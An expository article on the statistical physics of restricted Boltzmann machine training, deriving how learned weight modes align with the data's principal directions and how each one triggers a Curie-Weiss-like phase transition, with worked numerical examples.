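# Feature learning as a cascade of phase transitions

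## What is a restricted Boltzmann machine, and what counts as a phase transition in its training?

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and can generate new ones. If we pause training at intervals and draw a thousand samples from the model each time, the samples at first form one round cloud. Later they form two separate clusters, and later still each cluster splits in two, making four. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) derives this sequence for simplified data and finds that each split is a phase transition, the kind of change by which iron becomes magnetic as it cools. The paper also reports clusters splitting this way in an RBM trained on human genomes.

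The model is old, and small by current standards. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, recount that it was first called Harmonium and became popular once Geoffrey Hinton and others had a fast approximate way to train it. Engineers then used it to prepare deep networks for training, one layer at a time. Physicists have kept working on it because, as Thériault (2026) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, it is simple enough to analyse by hand but still shows some of the most puzzling behaviour of larger networks.

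### The model and its energy

An RBM has two layers. The visible units vᵢ hold the data, one unit per pixel of an image, say, or per gene. The hidden units hₐ hold no data of their own; they exist to create dependencies among the visible units. Connections run only between the layers, never within one, and the word "restricted" refers to this. An energy function assigns a number to every joint configuration of the two layers:

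E(v, h) = −Σᵢₐ vᵢWᵢₐhₐ − Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ − Σₐ cₐhₐ

Here Wᵢₐ is the weight of the connection between visible unit i and hidden unit a, and the biases bᵢ and cₐ push single units towards one value or the other. The Boltzmann distribution turns energies into probabilities:

p(v, h) = exp(−E(v, h)) / Z

The constant Z, called the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E) over all configurations and makes the probabilities add up to one. Configurations with lower energy are more probable, so a positive weight between two units makes it more likely that both are "on".

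In physics the exponent is −E/T, where T is the temperature. Physicists often write β for 1/T. At high temperature, all configurations are about equally likely. An RBM needs no separate temperature, because doubling every weight and bias has the same effect as halving T.

Practical RBMs mostly use binary units with values 0 and 1, while derivations tend to use −1 and +1, which lets theorists drop the biases. The two conventions describe the same distributions, with 0/1 weights four times as large as the corresponding ±1 weights. Given the visible layer, the hidden units are independent of one another, and a 0/1 hidden unit equals 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−cₐ − Σᵢ vᵢWᵢₐ)). A Gaussian hidden unit takes real values and is normally distributed with mean σ²Σᵢ vᵢWᵢₐ and variance σ².

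The choice matters for what the model can represent. With Gaussian hidden units and no biases, one can integrate the hidden layer out and get a formula for the visible units alone:

p(v) ∝ exp( (σ²/2) Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ Σₐ WᵢₐWⱼₐ )

With Gaussian hidden units, only products of two visible units appear. Summing over ±1 hidden units instead gives a product of hyperbolic cosines, one per hidden unit, and the logarithm of cosh x is x²/2 − x⁴/12 + …. The first term gives the Gaussian result with σ = 1. The later terms couple four or more visible units, so the binary model can capture patterns in the data that pairwise correlations miss, and Bachtis and colleagues use it for real data for this reason. These terms contribute little while the weights are small, so theory built on Gaussian hidden units is still informative about the start of training with binary ones.

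### The gradient: a data term minus a model term

Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-likelihood, the average of log p(v) over the data. For one data vector,

log p(v) = log Σₕ exp(−E(v, h)) − log Z

Differentiate this with respect to Wᵢₐ. The first part gives vᵢ times the average of hₐ when the visible layer is fixed at v. The second gives the average of vᵢhₐ over everything the model can generate. Averaging over the data leaves

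∂L/∂Wᵢₐ = ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩(data) − ⟨vᵢhₐ⟩(model)

A weight grows when the two units it connects are active together more often on the data than in the model's samples, and it stops changing when the two frequencies are equal.

The data term is easy to compute because the hidden units are independent once v is known. The model term is hard because it requires a sum over all configurations. The two-layer structure makes it possible to sum over one layer exactly, but about 2ⁿ terms remain, where n is the number of units in the smaller layer. One network that Bachtis and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits had 784 visible and 1,000 hidden units, so the sum would have about 10²³⁶ terms.

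In practice, researchers estimate the model term by Monte Carlo sampling. Gibbs sampling alternates between drawing the whole hidden layer given the visible one and drawing the whole visible layer given the hidden one. Contrastive divergence starts Gibbs chains at data points and runs them for only a few steps. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the same chains from one weight update to the next, so they can move away from the data. None of these methods is exact, and in a small test case in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026), the error in the estimated averages grew during training.

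### Principal directions and modes

The divisions into clusters happen along particular directions in the space of visible configurations. An example with two visible units shows what these directions are. The data are ten vectors: four copies of (+1, +1), four of (−1, −1), one (+1, −1) and one (−1, +1). Each unit averages zero. The correlation matrix C contains the average products of pairs of units. Its diagonal entries are 1, because (±1)² = 1, and its off-diagonal entries are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the units agree in eight vectors and disagree in two.

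Multiply C by the vector (1, 1) and the result is (1.6, 1.6), the same vector stretched by 1.6. Multiply it by (1, −1) and the result is (0.4, −0.4). Vectors that a matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of a correlation matrix are the principal directions of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. Here most of the variance, 1.6 out of a total of 2, lies along the diagonal on which the two units agree. (Where the averages are not zero, one subtracts them first.)

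The weights need a similar treatment, but the weight matrix is in general not square, and its rows and columns refer to different things. The singular value decomposition handles this. It writes any matrix as a sum of modes, each with a visible direction, a hidden direction and a strength called the singular value. Suppose an RBM with two visible and two hidden units has these weights:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
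|---|---|---|
| Visible unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Visible unit 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The decomposition gives a first mode of strength 1.41, with visible direction (0.71, 0.71) and hidden direction (0.6, 0.8), and a second of strength 0.71, with visible direction (0.71, −0.71) and hidden direction (0.8, −0.6). The visible directions are exactly the two principal directions of the data above. The network has spread each of them over both hidden units, so neither column of the weight matrix resembles a principal direction, and someone who inspected the hidden units one by one would miss them both.

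With Gaussian hidden units, the distribution of v depends on the weights only through the sums Σₐ WᵢₐWⱼₐ, as the formula above shows. In the example, these sums form a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, the squares of the two strengths. The matrix does not depend on the hidden directions, so rotating them in any way leaves the distribution of the model's samples unchanged. Decelle and Furtlehner point out that this is why such an RBM can recover the space that a set of patterns spans without recovering the patterns themselves.

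### The Curie-Weiss magnet

Weights change smoothly during training, a little at each update. For the samples to change abruptly, the distribution must respond abruptly to a smooth change in the weights. The simplest model with this property is the Curie-Weiss magnet, in which N units sᵢ = ±1 all interact equally with one another:

p(s) ∝ exp( (β/2N) (Σᵢ sᵢ)² )

The magnetization m of a configuration is the average value of its units. It is near 0 when about half the units are +1 and half are −1, and near ±1 when almost all units have the same value.

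Consider a single unit. The others act on it only through their average, which for large N is m, so it takes the value +1 with probability proportional to exp(βm) and −1 with probability proportional to exp(−βm). Its mean is then tanh(βm). Every unit is in the same position, so this mean must equal the m one started from:

m = tanh(βm)

*Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) solves the equation graphically, by plotting the line y = m and the curve y = tanh(βm), which passes through the origin with slope β and flattens towards ±1. If β is below 1, the curve is less steep than the line at the origin and stays closer to the axis, so the two meet only at m = 0. If β is above 1, the curve starts above the line for positive m but must cross it again, because it never exceeds 1. This crossing and its mirror image at negative m are two new solutions, which are ±0.86 at β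 = 1.5.

The solution m = 0 has not gone away, and a drawing alone cannot tell which solution the samples will follow. For that one needs the total probability of each magnetization, and two effects compete in it. Far more configurations have m near zero than near ±1, simply because there are more ways to balance pluses and minuses, while the energy favours agreement. For small m the two together give a weight of about

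exp( N [ (β − 1)m²/2 − m⁴/12 ] )

Below β = 1, this distribution has a single peak at zero. Above β = 1, it has two peaks with a minimum at zero between them, and the samples form two clusters. The peaks start at zero and move apart as β increases, with m about 0.17 at β = 1.01 and 0.50 at β = 1.1.

Even before the split, the magnetization fluctuates more from sample to sample as β approaches 1, because the peak at zero flattens. The susceptibility χ, defined as N times the variance of m, measures these fluctuations. Up to a factor of β, it also measures how strongly the magnet responds to a weak external field. Below the transition, χ = 1/(1 − β). Above it, χ is computed from the variance within one of the two clusters.

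| β | Magnetization m | Susceptibility χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.01 | ±0.17 | 49 |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.43 |

On both sides of β = 1, χ is inversely proportional to the distance from that point. Physicists write such a law as χ ∝ |β − 1|^(−γ) and call γ a critical exponent; here γ = 1. This is the value for mean-field models, in which each unit responds only to the average of the others. Magnets in which only near neighbours interact generally have other exponents. Measuring γ in a trained network therefore tests whether its transition belongs to the same class as this magnet's.

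### Why the number of units matters

Strictly, all of this holds only in the limit of infinitely many units. With finite N, every probability is a smooth function of β, so nothing can diverge. At β = 1, the weight above reduces to exp(−Nm⁴/12), which gives χ ≈ 1.17√N. The peak grows with size but stays finite, at roughly 12 for 100 units and 117 for 10,000.

The two clusters also separate clearly only in large systems. At β = 1.5, a magnetization at one of the peaks is more likely than a magnetization of zero by a factor of roughly exp(0.115N). For 10 units that factor is about 3, so samples often fall between the peaks. For 100 units it is about 100,000, and for 1,000 it is about 10⁵⁰. Real networks with hundreds or thousands of visible units are large enough for the infinite-size limit to be a good approximation, but confirming that a bump in χ reflects a transition requires comparing several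 sizes. The agreement is close for the magnet itself, as Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2014) showed in *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks* by comparing the magnetization of 100,000 simulated units with the theoretical curve near the critical point.

### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

The split at β = 1 is a continuous, or second-order, transition because the new value of m grows from zero without a jump. A discontinuous, or first-order, transition involves a jump. The same magnet has one when β stays above 1 and an outside field that favours +1 or −1 changes from negative to positive. The lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) explain that the magnetization is discontinuous where the field passes through zero. It jumps from one cluster's value to the other's.

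In practice the jump comes late. Kochmański and colleagues calculate that the cluster on the disfavoured side remains a local optimum until the field reaches a specific strength, so a sampler that starts there can stay there. Sweeping the field back produces a jump at a different point, which is called hysteresis. Discontinuous transitions are therefore awkward for any method whose samples must keep up with a changing model. Bachtis and colleagues argue that ordinary training passes through continuous transitions.

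A field that is present all along, even a weak one, also removes the continuous transition, because the magnetization is then never exactly zero and only grows faster around β = 1. The biases of an RBM act as fields, and the derivations set them to zero. Bachtis and colleagues expect the biases of a real network to raise the critical point slightly without changing the type of transition, but this expectation needs support from the measurements.

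### From the magnet to the RBM

In the Curie-Weiss magnet the two clusters are "all plus" and "all minus", which is no use for describing data. The Mattis model replaces them with an arbitrary pattern ξ, a list of values ξᵢ = ±1 such as the pixels of a black-and-white picture:

p(v) ∝ exp( (β/2N) (Σᵢ ξᵢvᵢ)² )

If we define new units sᵢ = ξᵢvᵢ, which equal +1 wherever v agrees with the pattern, we get the Curie-Weiss formula again. Every Curie-Weiss result carries over, with m now the overlap between v and the pattern. Above β = 1, the samples cluster around the pattern and around its negative.

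For an RBM with ±1 visible units, no biases and one Gaussian hidden unit of variance 1/N, the earlier formula for p(v) becomes exp((Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ)²/2N), up to normalization. If the weights lie along the pattern, wᵢ = wξᵢ, this is a Mattis model with β = w². The gradient makes w grow during training, which has the same effect on the samples as lowering the temperature. The model generates one cloud of samples while w is below 1, and the cloud splits when w passes 1.

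With several hidden units, the RBM has several patterns and becomes the Hopfield model, which John Hopfield proposed as a model of associative memory. The coupling between units i and j is the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over the stored patterns, divided by N. Mézard (2016), in *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations*, starts with the Hopfield model and rewrites it as an RBM with one Gaussian hidden unit per pattern. Two patterns allow four clusters, one around each pattern and one around each negative. If the patterns are uncorrelated and equally strong, all four clusters appear together at β = 1. For one cluster to split into two and then four, the directions must differ in strength, as they do when the patterns are correlated.

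The type of transition also depends on the number of patterns. In the theory of Bachtis and colleagues, the number of patterns stays fixed as the number of units grows, and the transitions are continuous. Mézard notes that when the number of patterns grows in proportion to the number of units, the clusters around stored patterns appear through a first-order transition. Describing training as a smooth cascade therefore depends on a few strong directions being dominant.

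All these transitions are changes in the model's samples, and a change in the weights alone does not count. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) solves a related model, without hidden units, in which the weights and the samples change at different times. The units there take real values under a single constraint on the length of the whole vector, and the training includes random noise. Early in training, the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix leaves the band of values that the noise produces, and the corresponding eigenvector begins to align with the data. This event is called detachment, and the samples at that point still spread almost evenly in all directions. Later, when the coupling is stronger, the samples acquire a large overlap with the learned direction. This second event, condensation, is the one that corresponds to the magnet's transition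 at β = 1.

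## Why does training pick out the principal directions of the data, strongest first?

The samples of an RBM can condense along a direction only after the weights have aligned with it. Training starts from small random weights that have no relation to the data. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017) showed in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines* that the likelihood gradient turns the modes of such a weight matrix towards the principal directions of the data. Each mode grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the variance of the data along it, so modes along directions with more variance grow faster and emerge first.

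The derivation is exact for a linear RBM, in which the visible and hidden units are all Gaussian. It is called linear because the average response of each hidden unit is a linear function of its inputs. For binary units, the same equations hold approximately when the weights are small.

### Deriving the growth law

Without connections, each visible unit of a linear RBM would have variance sᵥ² and each hidden unit would have variance sₕ². Suppose the data have mean zero, we can compute the model term exactly, and the learning steps are small enough to treat training as continuous in time.

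The data term comes first. Given a data vector v, hidden unit a has mean sₕ² Σⱼ vⱼWⱼₐ. Multiplying by vᵢ and averaging over the data gives sₕ² Σⱼ CᵢⱼWⱼₐ, where C is the correlation matrix of the data. The model term has the same form, with the correlation matrix M of the model's own samples in place of C. The gradient is the difference:

dW/dt = sₕ² (C − M) W

To find M, integrate out the hidden units. What remains is a Gaussian distribution for v, and it takes a simple form in the coordinates of the singular value decomposition. Let y be the coordinate of v along the visible direction of a mode with strength w. Then

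p(y) ∝ exp( −½ (1/sᵥ² − sₕ²w²) y² )

and the coordinates along different modes are independent of each other. The variance of a Gaussian is the inverse of the number in front of y² (leaving out the ½), so the model's samples have variance sᵥ²/(1 − sᵥ²sₕ²w²) along this mode. A stronger mode means a longer cloud of samples in its direction.

Now project the gradient onto a single mode, by multiplying it with the mode's visible direction on the left and its hidden direction on the right. With V for the variance of the data along the visible direction, the result is

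dw/dt = w sₕ² ( V − sᵥ²/(1 − sᵥ²sₕ²w²) )

The bracket is the variance of the data along the mode's direction minus the variance of the model's samples along it. A mode strengthens while the samples vary less than the data in that direction, and weakens while they vary more. The factor sₕ² measures how strongly hidden units respond to their inputs, and it multiplies the speed of all modes equally.

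The factor w in front is there because hidden units learn about the visible layer only through the weights. If w is zero, the hidden units have no correlation with the data along this mode, the gradient vanishes, and the mode never starts. A random start avoids this. It also explains why growth is exponential: what training adds to a mode is proportional to what the mode already has. While w is small, the model's variance is close to sᵥ² and

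w(t) ≈ w(0) exp( sₕ² (V − sᵥ²) t )

### The threshold and the final strength

The growth rate is positive only if V is greater than sᵥ². If the data vary less along a direction than an unconnected visible unit does, the rate is negative and the weight decays to zero, because hidden units can only add variance to the samples. The denominator 1 − sᵥ²sₕ²w² is never larger than 1, so the model's variance never falls below sᵥ² and is closest to the data's variance when w = 0.

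Above the threshold, growth stops when the two variances are equal. Setting the bracket to zero gives

w² = (V − sᵥ²)/(sᵥ²sₕ²V)

A linear RBM therefore learns every principal direction whose variance exceeds sᵥ², up to the number of hidden units, and its samples have the correct variance along each of these directions.

For ±1 units with small weights, both unit variances are 1 and the gradient becomes (C − I)W, where I is the identity matrix. *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Related Learning Dynamics* (Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner, 2018) derives this from a mean-field description. *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues, 2019) derives it by expanding the gradient directly, and adds that the weight vectors of all the hidden units at first align with the strongest eigenvector.

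With ±1 data of mean zero, the diagonal entries of C are all 1, so its eigenvalues average 1. Unless the units are uncorrelated, some eigenvalues are above the threshold of 1 and others are below it. The ten two-unit vectors of the previous section had eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. A binary RBM trained on them would at first strengthen the direction in which the units agree and weaken the other, both at rate 0.6.

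The formula for the final strength works less well for binary units, because it treats sᵥ² and sₕ² as fixed, while in the mean-field description both depend on the weights. When Decelle and colleagues include that dependence, the equations never settle if any mode starts above the threshold. The first modes to grow keep growing as the square root of time, and the threshold falls towards zero. So for a binary network the linear law is a guide to the early growth rates, but something else must determine the final weights.

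### How the modes find the principal directions

So far V has been the variance along a mode's direction. That direction starts out random and changes because the gradient also has components between modes, which rotate the modes.

With a single hidden unit, the weights form one vector, which we can split into components along the principal directions. Suppose the variances are 1, two directions have V = 5 and V = 2, and the two components start equal, so the vector is at 45 degrees to each direction. Early on, the first component grows like exp(4t) and the second like exp(t), so the ratio of the second to the first shrinks like exp(−3t). It continues to shrink this way even after growth slows, because with a single hidden unit the model term acts on both components by the same factor. The vector turns toward the stronger direction only because its component along that direction grows faster.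 The angle between them is about 13 degrees at t = 0.5 and less than 3 degrees at t = 1.

With several hidden units, the modes must also stay perpendicular to one another. Decelle and Furtlehner work out the case of two modes that lie in the plane of two principal directions. If θ is the angle between the first mode and the first principal direction, then

dθ/dt = −(sₕ²/2) (V₁ − V₂) · (w₁² + w₂²)/(w₁² − w₂²) · sin 2θ

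The rotation equations in the 2017 paper have a sign error, which Decelle and Furtlehner correct. Suppose V₁ is larger than V₂. If the first mode is the stronger one, θ falls to zero. If it is the weaker one, the rotation changes sign and the first mode turns towards the second principal direction. Either way, the stronger mode ends up along the direction with more variance. The rotation is slow when V₁ and V₂ are close, and when they are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the principal directions.

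In general, two modes stop rotating into each other when the data have zero correlation between the modes' visible directions. Principal directions are uncorrelated by definition.

### A worked example

Take unit variances again, with the modes already aligned, and three directions in which the data have variances 5, 2 and 0.8. Each mode starts at w = 0.01. In this setting Decelle and Furtlehner solve the growth law explicitly. With a factor of 2 that their printed solution lacks, it reads

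ln(w²/w₀²) − (1/V) ln( (g − w²)/(g − w₀²) ) = 2(V − 1)t

where w₀ is the initial strength and g = (V − 1)/V is the final value of w². The numbers are:

| Variance of the data, V | Initial growth rate | Final w² | Time when w² is half its final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.09 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | none: the mode decays |

When the first mode is half grown, the second has only reached w = 0.029, and its w² is less than 0.2% of its final value. The first mode's w² grows from 10% to 90% of its final value between t = 0.84 and t = 1.17. Very little then changes until t = 3.13, when the second mode's w² reaches 10% of its final value. The final variances of the samples are 5 and 2 in the first two directions, as in the data, and 1 in the third, where the data have a variance of 0.8.

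The variances differ by a factor of 2.5 but the growth rates differ by a factor of 4, because the growth rate depends on how far the variance exceeds the threshold. A direction just above the threshold can therefore take very long to appear, even if its variance is not much smaller than that of its neighbours.

### Why small initial weights keep the stages apart

Changing the initial strength in this example changes the times as follows:

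| Initial w | V = 5 half grown at | V = 2 half grown at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 4.09 |
| 0.001 | 1.63 | 6.39 |
| 0.0001 | 2.21 | 8.69 |

Starting a mode ten times smaller delays its rise by ln 10 divided by its growth rate. This delay is 0.58 for the first mode and 2.30 for the second, so each tenfold reduction widens the gap between them by about 1.7. The rise itself takes the same time, because it always begins when w is no longer tiny, and by then the mode's history makes no difference. From a small enough start, the waiting times become much longer than the rises, and training consists of long periods of little change separated by short bursts of learning.

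How small the initial weights must be to separate the modes depends on the data. With variances of 2.2 and 2 instead of 5 and 2, and a starting value of 0.01, the two modes reach half their final size only 0.66 time units apart, while each takes about 1.3 to 1.6 time units to rise. The two rises overlap and would look like one event. Separating them would take initial weights a few hundred times smaller.

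Bachtis and colleagues assume very small initial weights in their theory for this reason. Learning a direction then takes a time of order log N divided by its growth rate, where N is the number of visible units, so the stages also move further apart as N grows.

This account assumes that the model term, which stops the growth, is computed exactly. Tulinski and colleagues trained a binary Boltzmann machine without hidden units using samplers of different speeds. With the slowest sampler, the leading eigenvalue of the couplings reached 1.67, overshooting the optimum of 1.32. But approximate sampling doesn't always change the final solution. Decelle and Furtlehner cite an analysis by Karakida, Okada and Amari in which contrastive divergence brings a linear RBM to the same solution as the exact gradient.

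### Simulations and handwritten digits

Decelle and colleagues simulated a linear RBM and tracked the strengths of its modes and the likelihood. The modes detach one by one from the band of singular values that the random initial weights produce, and the likelihood rises each time a mode detaches. By the end of training, the visible directions of the modes coincide with the principal directions of the data.

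The growth law explains the steps in the likelihood. With unit variances, learning a direction of variance V raises the average log-likelihood by ½(V − 1 − ln V). In the worked example, the gain is 1.20 for the first direction and 0.15 for the second, with a plateau between them. Later steps are slower and smaller, so a training curve can look finished while directions above the threshold remain unlearned. However, the simulation confirms the equations only in the one model for which they are exact.

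The same paper also trains a binary RBM on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and shows its modes as pictures beside the principal components of the images. After one pass through the data, the first ten modes look like the principal components, but after ten passes the modes are visibly deformed. The 2018 paper repeats the comparison with 100 hidden units and 10,000 training images and finds the same result. That comparison starts from the second component because the visible biases already encode the first.

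These comparisons were made by eye on a single dataset, but they support the linear law where it should apply and show that it fails later. The number of surviving modes follows a similar pattern. In the 2017 network, which had 400 hidden units, the linear behaviour suggests a cutoff near the 50th mode, where stronger modes grow and weaker ones shrink. After long training, the cutoff was nearer the 250th. A threshold that falls as the weights grow would move the cutoff in that direction.

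### The same selection in older models

Decelle and colleagues present the selection of strong directions as already known, citing earlier work on linear autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow middle layer) and on what they call similar linear Boltzmann machines. For the Boltzmann machines, they cite Tipping and Bishop's *Mixtures of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysers* (1999), which derives principal component analysis as the maximum-likelihood solution of a Gaussian model with hidden variables.

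In that model, the visible vector is a linear function of a few hidden variables plus independent noise of variance σ² on every visible unit. Its variance is σ² in most directions and larger along the few that the hidden variables control. The best fit aligns those few directions with the leading eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the hidden variables account for the variance V − σ² that the noise does not. A linear RBM with sᵥ² = σ² can represent the same distributions of visible vectors, so it has the same threshold and the same optimum. The older result identifies the best solution, and the growth law adds the order in which gradient training learns the directions and how long each one takes.

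The order does not depend on having hidden units. Catania, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework For Overfitting In Energy-based Modeling*, study a Gaussian model whose visible units interact directly. The eigenvectors of its coupling matrix also rotate until they match those of the data. Each eigenvalue then evolves on its own and settles in a time proportional to 1/V², where V is the variance of the data along that direction, so a direction with twice the variance settles four times faster. But the equation for these eigenvalues has no factor like the w in the RBM's growth law, so they begin to move at once. The RBM's long wait and sudden growth come from having two layers, because training can only strengthen a connection to the hidden units that already exists.

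The threshold is also absent from some models. In the linear autoencoders of *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026), a direction's variance still determines how fast it is learned, but every direction with nonzero variance is eventually learned.

### Why this is not yet a phase transition

The distribution of samples changes smoothly during training, even though each mode's growth looks abrupt on a training curve. A linear RBM always generates a Gaussian cloud, which has a single peak. Learning a direction stretches the cloud along that direction without splitting it.

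Suppose the data form two tight clusters, with half of the vectors at +2.24 along some direction and half at −2.24, so the variance along that direction is 5. A trained linear RBM reproduces this variance exactly, but its samples are densest at zero, where there are no data, and about 38% of them lie closer to zero than to either cluster. Longer training cannot fix this, because the gradient depends on the data only through the matrix C. The model therefore learns the same thing from two clusters as from a single elongated cloud with the same correlations.

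The formula for the model's variance contains a hint of the transition. With unit variances it is 1/(1 − w²), which has the same form as the susceptibility 1/(1 − β) of the Curie-Weiss magnet below its critical point. It diverges at w² = 1. A linear RBM never reaches this point, since its final w² is 1 − 1/V. Beyond it, the linear RBM's formula no longer defines a distribution, because configurations would become more probable without limit the further they were from zero. A binary RBM's units are restricted to ±1, so it can cross the same point and still have a well-defined distribution. Decelle and colleagues place the end of the linear regime there. Once a mode has crossed, the model's samples acquire a magnetization along it, and the Gaussian expression for the model term no longer holds.

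## How does learning one direction become a phase transition?

Bachtis and colleagues work out how an RBM with ±1 visible units crosses the critical point that a linear RBM never reaches. They consider data with a single pattern and an RBM with a single hidden unit. In their account, the data term first makes the weights grow towards the pattern. The susceptibility then diverges, and afterwards the model term grows until it cancels the data term and stops the weights from growing.

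### The data and the network

The data come from a Mattis model with β above 1, so they form two clusters whose overlaps with the pattern ξ are ±m, where m is the positive solution of m = tanh(βm). For large N, the units within a cluster are nearly independent, with mean mξᵢ in one cluster and −mξᵢ in the other. The sign cancels in a product of two units, so for any two different units

⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩(data) = m²ξᵢξⱼ

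The network has N visible units with values ±1, one Gaussian hidden unit of variance 1/N, and no biases. Its weights form a single vector. If that vector equals √β times the pattern, the network's distribution exactly matches the data's, so the only question is how training reaches those weights. According to *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2011), using a hidden unit also needs less storage than a Hopfield network, with 900 visible units requiring 900 weights per pattern instead of 404,550 pairwise couplings.

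The variance of 1/N makes the energy proportional to N. The logarithm of the number of configurations is also proportional to N, so the two remain comparable as N grows, as in the Curie-Weiss magnet, and the transition occurs at weights of order 1.

### The weight equation

Given the visible units, the hidden unit has mean (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. The likelihood gradient is therefore

dwᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ ( ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩(data) − ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩(model) )

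Inserting the data correlations turns the data term into m²ξᵢ · (1/N) Σⱼ ξⱼwⱼ.

For the model term it helps to fix h instead of v. The visible units are then independent, with means tanh(hwᵢ), and summing over them leaves a distribution for h alone:

p(h) ∝ exp( −Nh²/2 + Σₖ ln cosh(hwₖ) )

Everything in the exponent is proportional to N, so in a large network h is almost always very close to a maximum, at h* or −h*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

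h* = (1/N) Σₖ wₖ tanh(h*wₖ)

The model's correlations are tanh(h*wᵢ) tanh(h*wⱼ), and the gradient becomes

dwᵢ/dt = m²ξᵢ · (1/N) Σₖ ξₖwₖ − h* tanh(h*wᵢ)

The equation for h* always has the solution h* = 0. Let q be the average squared weight, (1/N) Σₖ wₖ². Since tanh x is less than x for positive x, the right-hand side of the equation is less than qh* for positive h*, so a positive solution requires q above 1. Until q exceeds 1, the model term is zero in the limit of infinite size, and only the data term acts on the weights.

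Define the overlap of the weights with the pattern as U = (1/√N) Σᵢ ξᵢwᵢ. Multiplying the weight equation by ξᵢ/√N and summing gives

dU/dt = m²U, so U(t) = U(0) exp(m²t)

The components of the weight vector perpendicular to the pattern do not change during this stage. If U(0) is negative, the weights grow towards −ξ instead, which produces the same distribution of samples.

### Why the susceptibility diverges

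While q is below 1, h fluctuates around zero. For small h we can replace ln cosh x by x²/2, which gives

p(h) ∝ exp( −(N/2)(1 − q)h² )

This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(N(1 − q)). A visible unit responds to h with mean hwᵢ, so the correlation between two different units in the model's samples is

⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩(model) ≈ wᵢwⱼ / (N(1 − q))

Each of these correlations is tiny, which is why they had no effect in the weight equation. But there are about N² pairs, and the susceptibility adds them all up. It is N times the variance of the samples' overlap with the pattern, or (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ⟨vᵢvⱼ⟩. The terms with i = j contribute 1 and the others contribute U²/(N(1 − q)). Once the weights lie along the pattern, U²/N equals q, and

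χ = 1 + q/(1 − q) = 1/(1 − q)

This is the Curie-Weiss formula with q in place of β. χ diverges at q = 1 with critical exponent γ = 1. Bachtis and colleagues define χ without dividing by N, which changes its size but not the exponent.

The formula also describes feedback. Suppose chance gives the visible units a small overlap δ with the pattern. With aligned weights of size w, the hidden unit's mean shifts by wδ, which shifts the visible units' overlap by w²δ = qδ. That shifts the hidden unit again, and so on. The total response is 1 + q + q² + …, which equals 1/(1 − q) for q < 1. At q = 1 the successive shifts no longer shrink, so any small overlap sustains itself.

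### Where the growth stops

Suppose the weights are now fully aligned, wᵢ = wξᵢ. The model is a Mattis model with inverse temperature w². Write μ for the overlap of its samples with the pattern, so that μ = tanh(w²μ) and h* = wμ. The weight equation reduces to

dw/dt = w (m² − μ²)

As in the linear RBM, the weight multiplies the difference between a data quantity and a model quantity. But here μ is exactly zero until w reaches 1. It then rises steeply, approximately as √(3(w² − 1)), with the same exponent of 1/2 that Kochmański and colleagues derive for the magnet. The weight itself passes through 1 without a jump or kink.

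The weight stops growing when μ = m. The data satisfy m = tanh(βm) and the samples satisfy μ = tanh(w²μ), so the two overlaps are equal only if w² = β. The final weight is therefore w = √β, and the hidden unit settles at h* = √β · m.

The paper's formula for h* can be read as √β · m or as √(βm), but only the first satisfies the end-point condition h* = w tanh(h*w). With h* = √β · m, the right-hand side is √β · tanh(βm) = √β · m, as required. The second reading would require √m = tanh(β√m), but for β = 1.4 the two sides are 0.90 and 0.85.

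### A worked example

For β = 1.4, solving m = tanh(1.4m) gives m = 0.814, so the growth rate m² is 0.663. If the weights start as independent random numbers of typical size 0.1, then U(0) is typically about 0.1. For N = 900, the transition requires U = √900 = 30, a 300-fold increase, which takes ln(300)/0.663 = 8.6 time units. The table lists the component along the pattern, w = U/√N, computed with the infinite-size formulas.

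| Time | w | Susceptibility χ | Overlap of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 0.94 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 8.6 | 1 | diverges | 0 |
| 9.1 | 1.14 | 1.0 | ±0.75 |
| 9.6 | 1.17 | 0.71 | ±0.80 |
| End | 1.18 | 0.64 | ±0.81 |

For more than half of the waiting time, the samples show almost no visible change while the weight vector turns toward the pattern. The vector starts nearly perpendicular to the pattern, reaches 45 degrees from it at about t = 5.1, and is within 6 degrees of it at the transition. The samples then move most of the way to their final overlap in half a time unit. In a real network of 900 units, the susceptibility would peak at about 35 instead of diverging.

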